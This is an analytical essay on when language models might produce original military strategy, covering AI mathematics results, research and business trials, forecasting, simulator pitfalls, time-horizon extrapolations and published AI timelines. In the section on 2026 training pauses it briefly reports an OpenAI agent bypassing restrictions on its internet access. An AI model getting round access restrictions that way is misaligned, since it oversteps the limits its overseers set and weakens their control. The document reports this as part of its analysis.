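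Only the first of these needs a mathematician's judgement, and experts had already vetted that statement. Military planners have nothing like the other three.

It is harder to say how much of the proof was Claude's. Alpöge says that he steered the research towards a promising approach and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He also admits that he published before he had mastered the surrounding mathematics. A Japanese summary of his statement, HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), adds that Claude supplied important ideas for combining existing methods. So a person chose the direction, and the model probably contributed ideas as well as labour. Progress was also fast. Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis when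 asked a few months earlier, though it produced a smaller result along the way.

### New ideas or more labour?

Some of the mathematics resembles excellent staff work, in that it develops existing ideas. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, rests on sound mathematics. Five outside physicists accepted the result on 10 November, although they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page argument. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s, which would mean the field lacked effort more than ideas.

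Other results are harder to explain that way. One October manuscript proves a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis and describes its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari as saying that nobody had imagined proving such a result without proving the full hypothesis too. OpenAI also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain kind of problem. If the disproof holds up, a model has refuted something that nearly every expert had long accepted, which *Mean Articulation Machines* says current language models cannot do.

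Recognising an idea's value is a separate task from having the idea. On 4 December New Scientist reported that outside researchers had found the solution to a harder problem in a published OpenAI paper than the one the model had been working on. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу* relays the story and credits people with recognising the result's value.

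The consequences outside mathematics are also uncertain. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expected some to follow once people understood the ideas. A strategic insight has to be useful in the war at hand, so its uses can't take years to emerge, as those of a mathematical result can.

### An enzyme and two research projects

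Laboratory science also has a verifier, but it is slower. On 23 September Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts can be true, because a model can find something important in data that other people collected and only half understood. But the episode is poor evidence that a model can start from nothing. Researchers could test how much Claude added by giving the group's notes to other biologists and counting how many reach the same conclusion.

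Models have done worse at research without a clear right answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but in both case studies the researchers behind the original work rejected the results. A further run of one case study with GPT-5.6 Sol ended much the same way. Two cases are very few, and researchers may favour their own approach to a question. Still, the results resemble those of military trials, in which models handled the detailed work well and people judged what was worth doing.

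Si, Hashimoto and Yang first found that experts rated a model's proposals for research on language models as more novel than those of human researchers. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), they randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out either a model's idea or a person's, and each spent more than 100 hours on it. Reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores fell much further for the model's ideas than for the human ones, which removed the model's apparent advantage. The model dated from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Still, trials in which officers rate plans only on paper may overstate how good a model's plans are.

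### Business advice and forecasting

Business is closer to war because it involves rivals and incomplete information. In the study that Csaszar cites in the *Strategy Science* debate, investors preferred a model's business plans to those of entrepreneurs. *The Crowdless Future?* (Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) measured novelty separately, using a contest for business ideas that reuse materials instead of throwing them away. It compared entries from people with entries that GPT-4 produced under human guidance. Each of 300 evaluators rated 13 of the 234 entries. They rated the human entries as more novel, both on average and among the most unusual ones, but gave the GPT-4 entries higher scores for viability, value and overall quality. This is encouraging for the use of models as planning assistants but discouraging for the prospect of novel strategic insight, although GPT-4 is now a very old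 model.

Neither study measured whether the ideas made money, but *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis and colleagues, did. The researchers gave randomly selected small-business owners in Kenya a GPT-4-based adviser on WhatsApp, and compared their revenue and profits with those of owners without one. The adviser had no clear effect on average. Owners who had been doing well improved by about 15%, while those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse. A weak army might likewise gain little from a model's advice, or be harmed by it, if its officers could not tell which suggestions to follow.

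Forecasting tournaments test a skill that strategists need. Manstein's plan, for example, depended on predicting that the Allies would advance into Belgium. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a tournament called ForecastBench, which compares models with the general public and with superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events. It scores them by the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. In October 2025 superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101. The institute projected then that models would catch up around November 2026, so the gap may have closed by now.

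That is evidence that models can reason well from incomplete information. But the organisers write the questions and list the possible outcomes, while a strategist has to think of outcomes nobody has listed. An enemy will also change its plans if it learns of the strategist's, which makes war harder to predict than an election, where a forecast rarely changes the result.

### Five features that separate these fields from war

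| Feature | Mathematics | Biology | Business | Forecasting | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Proof checker | Experiments | Profits, mixed with luck | The event itself | Victory or defeat, mixed with luck |
| Cheap repeated trials | Yes | Some | Few | Many questions, each with one outcome | No |
| Complete information | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Opponent who adapts | No | Rarely | Competitors | Rarely | The enemy |
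| Public data | Nearly all | Much | Some | Most | History and doctrine, few current plans |

The evidence that language models produce original ideas is best in mathematics, which differs from war on every feature in the table, and weak in business, which resembles war most. Five fields are too few to show which feature matters most, but games help because they make it possible to examine the features separately.

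Pluribus, a poker program, beat elite professionals in 2019, even though they hid their cards and could change how they played. Cicero, which Meta published in 2022, is a closer case because it included a language model. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, make alliances and betray one another for control of Europe. Over 40 online games against people, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than once. The language model handled the conversation, and a separate planning program trained through self-play chose the moves.

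Machines can play poker and Diplomacy well despite hidden information and live opponents. But both games have exact rules, a clear result and unlimited practice, so the most likely obstacles in war are the lack of a reliable way to judge a strategy and the difficulty of testing it many times. Secrecy is a less fundamental obstacle, because a defence ministry can give a model its own classified plans, though not the enemy's.

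### What a simulator can supply

A simulator would narrow most of these gaps. It can run thousands of battles overnight, hide each side's units from the other and let models play the enemy. It would narrow the verifier gap least, because it checks only whether a plan wins in the simulated war.

Even in mathematics, a check can verify something other than the argument it was meant to verify. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. A team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that its models may have produced two different proofs. The mismatch seems to have done no harm because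 both were about the same precisely stated problem, but a simulator and a real campaign share no such statement.

Searching through a large number of plans makes the simulator's errors worse. Some plans score well because they are good and some because the simulator happens to flatter them, so the plan with the highest score probably owes its place to both. If true quality and error are independent and follow bell curves, then on average

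real advantage = apparent advantage × *V* / (*V* + *E*)

where *V* is the variance, a measure of spread, of the plans' true quality and *E* is the variance of the simulator's errors. If the two are equal, a plan that seems 16 percentage points more likely to win than the average plan is really about 8 points better. It's still worth having, but half of the supposed insight is an error.

Gross flaws are more dangerous. Suppose a simulator leaves out traffic jams, so any number of tanks can use one forest road at full speed, and one plan in 10,000 exploits this well enough to win every simulated battle. A staff that tried ten plans would have a 0.1% chance of including such a plan. The chance is 63% with 10,000 plans and over 99% with 50,000. The false plan would rank above a sound original plan that raised the real chance of victory from 50% to 70%. It would also look like genius, because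 it would be surprising and win every simulation, and experienced officers would object to it, as they did to Manstein's plan, partly because of the forest roads.

Lean's developers face a smaller version of this problem, because a bug in the checker could let a false proof through. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of its core in several languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Armed forces could do the same by having three teams build simulators separately, but the flaws would not be independent, because the teams would read the same doctrine and use the same data from past wars. If the flaws were independent, a plan with a one-in-10,000 chance of exploiting a flaw in each simulator would exploit flaws in all three once in a trillion times. But if all three simulators underestimated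 how quickly a population turns against an occupier, the same bad plan would succeed in all of them.

An army can test some parts of a plan before a war. It can send a column down a similar road, time it or measure how much fuel it burns, and use the results to correct the simulator. Before the German attack of May 1940, a traffic trial could have shown whether the tanks would reach the Meuse on time, but not whether the French would move their reserves to meet them.

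## When models might reach the threshold: extrapolations and forecasts

No public trial or wargame has shown a model devising original strategy, so any estimate of when one might must rest on extrapolating a trend or on someone's judgement. Growth of thirteen-fold a year compounds to 169-fold in two years and about 2,200-fold in three. If that growth is in effective compute, it doesn't yield a date, because nobody knows how much effective compute original strategy requires. The same growth in the time horizon would yield dates only for software tasks.

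### Extending the time horizon

The last value on METR's older set of tasks was at least 16 hours, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. The wait for either one is

wait = doubling time × log₂(target length / 16 hours)

which comes to 3.4 doublings for the month and 7.0 for the year.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Working month | Working year |
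|---|---|---|---|
| 99 days | 13-fold | February 2027 | February 2028 |
| 4 months | 8-fold | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 196 days | 3.6-fold | January 2028 | December 2029 |

The choice of doubling rate shifts the projected date for a horizon of one working month by 11 months, and for one working year by 22 months. An error in the starting value matters less. If the true horizon in March was 32 hours, twice the estimate, every date would be earlier by the time one doubling takes, which is three to six and a half months.

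Only one rough check has been possible since then. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in early September, reportedly finishes tasks that take a person about a working week. By then the 99-day trend would have reached 53 hours, the four-month trend 43 and the 196-day trend 29, so a 40-hour week is closest to the four-month trend. Extrapolating from 40 hours in September with METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months gives a working month in April 2027 and a working year in May 2028. METR had changed its tasks in between, so the close agreement may be partly luck.

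Earlier extrapolations gave dates that now look too late. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the original study's main authors recalls that extending the long-run trend had suggested models would reach the one-working-month threshold in 2030. The same slope now gives January 2028, because models have since improved faster than the trend.

### What a month-long horizon would mean

These dates are for self-contained software tasks that a model completes half the time, and requiring 80% success makes them later. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. A factor of four is two doublings, or eight months on the four-month trend, which moves the working month to the end of 2027 and the working year to March 2029. The January note adds that some tasks are worth automating only at 98% success or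 more, because a failure is damaging and hard to spot.

Estimates based on real work put the dates even later. Naam estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes his upward adjustment for vague or impossible tasks set by researchers and for faults in the models' tools. Extrapolating from test scores gives task lengths 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

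A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months on the four-month trend. Naam accepts this arithmetic, but horizons on real work are also growing more slowly. If the 50% horizon of OpenAI's agents on the company's own research, roughly 2.2 hours in October 2026, keeps growing about five-fold a year, it will reach a working month around mid-2029 and a working year in early 2031.

Models also scored low on a new test of long office tasks. In November the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, which gives agents realistic tasks in 11 fields and up to eight hours for each. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law. Only one scored above zero in finance, where agents had to find what they needed among thousands of files, a task closer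 to a staff officer's daily work than fixing a program is.

The scores probably somewhat understate what models can do. Safety filters blocked some of the work, and Astra ranks first if the three affected fields are excluded. Test designers also tend to choose tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage in a year or two. The METR note acknowledges this about its own field. A low score on a new test is therefore normal and is little help in predicting how long scores will stay low.

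Very long horizons are hard even to define. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last for months involve other people. The note leaves open whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or do the whole job alone. METR has no tasks that involve going back and forth with a person, so its data can't be used to settle this. At thirteen-fold growth, the horizon would pass 35,000 hours in March 2029, which is more than 17 working years, and it is not clear what a single task of that length would be.

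### Why no task length equals an insight

METR measures a task's length by timing people who complete it, so it cannot assign a length to producing an idea that nobody has had before.

Timing people on a historical problem would not solve this. Suppose a thousand officers had worked on the German army's problem for three months in 1939 and only Manstein had found the Ardennes plan. METR's method averages the times of successful attempts, so the task would count as about 500 hours long, the same as a routine programming project that any competent engineer finishes in three months. Manstein's task was hard because so few people would ever have succeeded at it, and a time horizon does not measure that.

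Even within software, task length can be a poor guide to whether a model will succeed. On one set of paid programming jobs mentioned in the METR note, OpenAI found no link between a job's price, which should roughly track the hours involved, and a model's chance of success. The note's author does not know why. Outside software, the horizon can be far shorter, by a factor of 40 to 100 for using a computer by looking at the screen. The note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

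Nobody has measured a time horizon for strategy, or shown that one exists. If strategy had a horizon 100 times shorter than software's and it grew at the same rate, strategy would run 22 months behind software if horizons double every 99 days, and about three and a half years behind if they double every 196 days.

Forecasters have the same trouble with a much simpler threshold. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This means an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much models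 improve a general's ideas.

### General forecasts and their definitions

Several groups have published dates for broader abilities. The definitions matter as much as the dates.

| Forecaster | Ability | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Tasks that take a person weeks | 2027, if the trend holds |
| Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (median) |
| AI Futures, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
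| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | 2050 (median, if it arrives before 2100) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | 2047 (same condition) |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes the most modest claim. It extends the time horizon by less than a year and is consistent with every row of the extrapolation above, since even the 196-day trend reaches two working weeks during 2027.

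The AI Futures forecasts have changed quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because measured growth was faster. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

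By November the group was forecasting a more ambitious milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. This is, roughly, an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027. They rushed out the update and warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusion.

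The change followed a single report on Anthropic's research, which is a reason for caution. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, *AI 2027*. They raised this to about 75% in July. After the report, they judged AI's contribution to research to be five months ahead of the scenario. These are different measures, so they can both be right, but a forecast based on one would give a very different date from a forecast based on the other.

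In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He also thinks people are reacting too strongly to news they could have expected from the companies' statements.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is far more cautious, partly because its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is demanding. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree such a system exists before 2100. Combined with a median date of 2050, that implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially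 underestimating progress.

None of these forecasts sets a strict bound on when a model could produce original strategy. A model could produce one brilliant campaign plan without matching lawyers and accountants, so the insight could come before AGI. It could also come after, because a system that beat nine out of ten staff officers would be a superb planner but might still lack original insight. The officers who drew up Germany's conventional first plan in 1939 were probably better than nine out of ten of their colleagues too. An Automated Coder's skills are even further from what strategy requires, though it could speed up the research that leads there.

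### Marcus on malpractice

In 2024, Gary Marcus argued in *Could GPT-5 revolutionize military strategy?* that letting such models run a war would be malpractice. Some of his examples have held up better than others.

Marcus's chess example has held up worst. He wrote that GPT-4 made illegal moves and played about as well as the top programs of 1976. A language model on its own still plays much worse than a dedicated chess program, but an agent can run such a program and relay its moves. The example is now a warning only about models that work without tools.

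His other game was rock-paper-scissors, which he said models play like a small child who has not grasped the point. An agent can fix this too, by choosing its moves at random. Otherwise, an opponent can exploit any predictable pattern in its play. Against a model that played rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, someone who always played paper would win 50% of rounds and lose 25%. Armies face the same danger if they take their plans from a model that gives similar answers to everyone.

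Marcus's more general argument still holds. Wars depend on thousands of changing variables, such as politics and climate, so nobody can simulate them perfectly. Special-purpose programs have done best in games with stable rules, and no result since then has shown that practice in a simulator produces good strategy in a real war. Human strategists can't simulate wars perfectly either, so the argument doesn't show that they will stay ahead.

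He also called models unstable in almost everything they do, and an incident in spring 2026 shows why that still matters. Toyo Keizai's *米中AI覇権競争には軍事衝突のリスクが潜んでいた* relays a CNN report that an analyst at U.S. Special Operations Command used a language model that wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear material. The model appears to have combined secret intercepts with information from the internet. Aircraft carrying armed troops had already taken off to board the ship when officials, still looking for confirmation, discovered the error minutes before the operation. One person involved said the incident could have started a war with China.

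That strongly supports the word "malpractice", but running a war requires a more reliable model than suggesting ideas for one. A commander who hands over control needs a model that is almost never badly wrong, while a planner looking for ideas can tolerate many bad ones as long as somebody can pick out the good one.

Marcus's *GPT-5 and irrational exuberance* predicted that GPT-5 would not give anyone an insuperable military advantage, and nothing public since the model's release in August 2025 suggests that it did. His reasons have held up less well. He wrote that such models "regurgitate ideas; they don't invent them", which the mathematical results of 2026 contradict as a general claim. He also endorsed the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati's view that they have no idea how to plan, but Mythos Preview has since completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network. His arguments therefore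 do not settle what later models will do.

### Scharre on machine speed

Paul Scharre's dates are much later, and they concern a different event. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he described three stages:

- **Five to ten years:** More drones with a little more autonomy, and software that takes over routine office work. The time needed to pass a target from a satellite image to the artillery might fall from hours to minutes.
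- **Fifteen to twenty years:** Small swarms of drones, and more use of AI to generate courses of action and write intelligence reports.
- **Thirty to forty years:** Something close to "hyperwar", in which fighting moves too fast for people to manage the tactics.

He makes an exception for cyberspace, where he expects attackers and defenders to hand control to machines much sooner.

All of this concerns how fast armed forces fight and how much they delegate to machines. Scharre stresses that physics will still limit the pace of war. An exchange of missiles might take several hours, and even a lightning ground invasion would take days or weeks. A war could reach machine speed without anyone having a new idea. Scharre quotes Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, who worried about how to respond to an enemy whose machines made bad decisions but made them faster. A machine could also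 produce an original plan long before hyperwar. Manstein's plan took months to win approval and would have been just as original if a machine had written it.

Scharre's forecast for the middle stage already looks too late. In 2025 the Air Force tested tools that generate courses of action, and in June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network. Scharre was describing wide use rather than trials, so these events do not refute him, but they suggest that staffs will adopt planning tools sooner than he expected.

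Scharre comes closer to the question of insight when he discusses nuclear warning. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, decided that an alarm showing five American missiles was false, partly because a real attack would have used far more. Scharre doubts that a machine would reliably make such a judgement, because nobody has training data for a surprise attack or a way to check in advance whether the system would recognise one. When the interviewer suggested that a language model might know enough to reason as Petrov did, Scharre left that possibility open but questioned how reliably it would do so.

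### Military authors who expect it sooner

The military theorist Ben Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University Press, expects AI to exceed human cognitive ability within "the next decade or less" and suggests that rapid gains could begin as soon as 2030. He thinks this would immediately and totally disrupt strategic thought. He imagines ten thousand digital versions of Clausewitz and other theorists, working in milliseconds and adding war concepts that nobody has discovered.

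Zweibelson's main argument is that once an AI can write one doctoral thesis as good as a person's, a company can run a thousand copies of that AI, and the copies can use what they learn to improve the next version. He wrote in February 2026 that models could not yet produce such a thesis on their own. The mathematics released that October makes this look more plausible.

The rest of Zweibelson's argument depends on his definition of AGI as an intellect that greatly exceeds people in every relevant field. If those fields include strategy, AGI produces original strategy by definition, and the only open question is when it arrives. To judge the timing, he relies on writers such as Leopold Aschenbrenner and Nick Bostrom and on rising exam scores. He offers no evidence that strategic ability is improving, and he accepts that delays or bottlenecks might prevent AGI.

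Two other recent pieces of military writing are more cautious and give no dates, though neither rules out a machine producing a good idea. Hochfellner (2026) argues in *Operational Art In The Digital Age* that AI can increasingly support and even emulate parts of operational planning, but warns officers not to rely on it uncritically. Gallitelli draws on Clausewitz to argue that friction and uncertainty will keep human judgement indispensable.

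Nobody appears to have published a forecast of when models will produce novel strategic insight. Zweibelson comes closest, giving a ten-year range but no probability. The careful forecasters predict when AI will reach milestones in coding, research and general intelligence, while the military authors discuss strategy without giving dates that could be scored. A proper forecast would need to specify an event that judges could recognise, such as a model's plan beating the best human plans in a series of games against officers who were free to adapt.

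### Compute, money and power

According to Epoch AI, the cost of training the largest models is rising 3.5-fold a year, while AI chip performance per dollar is rising 49% a year. Together, these imply that training compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, close to the five-fold growth reported. If costs keep rising at this rate and the largest training run costs $1 billion today, the largest run in three years would cost about $43 billion.

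If spending on training stopped growing, better chips and a three-fold yearly gain in efficiency would still raise effective compute about 4.5-fold a year. A thousand-fold gap would then take 4.6 years to close, compared with 2.7 years at thirteen-fold yearly growth. Efficiency gains might also shrink if some of them depend on ever larger training runs.

The supply of chips also limits training compute. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, while training compute is growing five-fold. If a company's largest training run used 5% of the world's AI chips this year, it would need 10% next year and 80% in four years, unless it trained for longer. So five-fold growth can last for some years but not indefinitely.

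Power and construction matter mainly after 2027. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, takes about two years to build. Companies have therefore already started on most of the sites they will use in 2028. The largest known site has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI expects one of Meta's sites to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, and expects the main trends to continue through 2030. If they do, a shortage of compute is unlikely to stop the software horizon from reaching a working year on the faster trends, but it could delay progress in forecasts that depend on growth into the 2030s.

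### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026 for safety reasons. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. In September, after an agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access, the company said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved a release planned for October.

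Pauses this short barely change the dates. On the 99-day trend, losing two weeks leaves the horizon about 9% shorter than it would have been and delays every milestone by the same two weeks. Zvi mentions in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released new versions of its Astra and Sol models by late November. A pause by one company also leaves its rivals free to continue.

By contrast, a year-long pause by all the leading companies would delay the point when models can complete software tasks that take a person a working year. The delay would be about a year, or somewhat less if researchers kept improving their methods during the pause. AI Futures assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown in its 2027 forecast. Whether governments or companies will agree to one depends on politics, so its likelihood can't be estimated from a growth curve.

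### AI that speeds up AI research

The strongest reason to expect faster growth is the finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the redacted evidence as having several plausible readings. Infobae reports that METR's researchers would not be surprised if the true speedup were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but they changed their minds about possible obstacles several times during the study and have little confidence in that conclusion.

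People disagree about the cause of the speed-up. METR is confident that faster growth in compute was not responsible. Luisa Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up but would not explain why it has lasted. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the speed-up. He adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these answers very little weight, because speeding up one person's work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

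If the cause is AI itself, each improvement could speed up the next, and the extrapolated date would depend heavily on how quickly the doubling time changes. The four-month trend from March 2026 reaches a working year in July 2028. That date would move to December 2027 if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, or to May 2029 if each took 10% longer. In the faster case, the doubling times add up to only 40 months (4 / 0.1), at which point the horizon would become infinite. The METR note describes a good argument that something like this must happen eventually, since a true AGI could do a task of any length. But it says there is little data on how sharply the trend will bend, and that this one assumption can move AI Futures' date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

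Faster research would not necessarily bring original strategy closer. METR found acceleration in well-defined tasks, and twice as much progress of that kind would still leave models without a way to learn which campaign plans are good. Automated researchers might invent a training method that needs no verifier, but extrapolating from a growth rate cannot predict such a discovery.

### Slow and fast adoption

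Slow military adoption is more likely to delay the use of a model's strategic idea than the idea itself. Classified networks can run models much older than those on the market. When the War College's assistant, Donovan, misled a team in July 2025, it was running on a model 14 months old. If horizons double every 99 days, the best available model has a horizon about 20 times as long as that of a model that old.

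The lag may be shrinking. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* reports that in August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil to its internal AI platform, giving its workforce access to a leading company's models for planning and logistics documents. In October the U.S. Army announced that a corps headquarters had tested AI planning tools in an exercise with British and Polish partners, according to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*. Australia has opened a laboratory that can run long virtual naval wargames, where a model could try out many plans.

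A serious accident could reverse this. Eurasia Review warns that events invented for an exercise could lose the labels marking them as fictional as they pass between AI systems, and reach a commander as fact. Something similar happened without AI in 1979, when American fighters took off because a recorded attack scenario had entered the warning system by mistake. If the Chinese ship had been boarded because of a false report, officers might have lost access to language models for years.

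### Disputes about the rate and about the threshold

Naam and AI Futures agree that models are getting better at long tasks but disagree about how fast this is happening in real work. METR and the economists Naam cites also disagree about the pace. They explain Anthropic's speed-up differently, so they disagree about whether it will last. New evidence arrives every few months. The fast forecasts will look wrong if OpenAI's agents still complete only about a third of four-to-eight-hour research tasks at the end of 2027, and Naam's will look wrong if the agents complete nearly all of them.

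Marcus, McBride and Denzel disagree with the optimists about the threshold, so a faster growth rate does not answer their objections. Marcus thought in 2023 that a technology not yet invented would do most of the work of scientific discovery. McBride thinks current language models cannot make a strategic breakthrough, and Denzel thinks a better model cannot settle conflicting objectives. Zweibelson also disagrees with these three about the threshold, since he assumes that a sufficiently intelligent machine must be a great strategist.

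The forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and AI Futures are more than 20 years apart, partly because the groups disagree about the rate of progress and partly because they use different thresholds. The panel requires a machine to excel in every non-physical occupation, whereas AI Futures requires it to excel only in AI research. The gap would shrink if both groups forecast the same thing, but nobody knows by how much. Scharre's dates depend more on what armed forces choose to delegate than on the rate or the threshold.

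The threshold matters more than the rate of improvement when forecasting original strategy. Choosing between the 99-day and 196-day trends makes less than two years' difference to when models are projected to complete software tasks that take a person a working year. But someone who sees a 40% chance that no amount of effective compute is enough cannot consistently put the chance of reaching original strategy through more effective compute above 60% by any date, however fast models improve.
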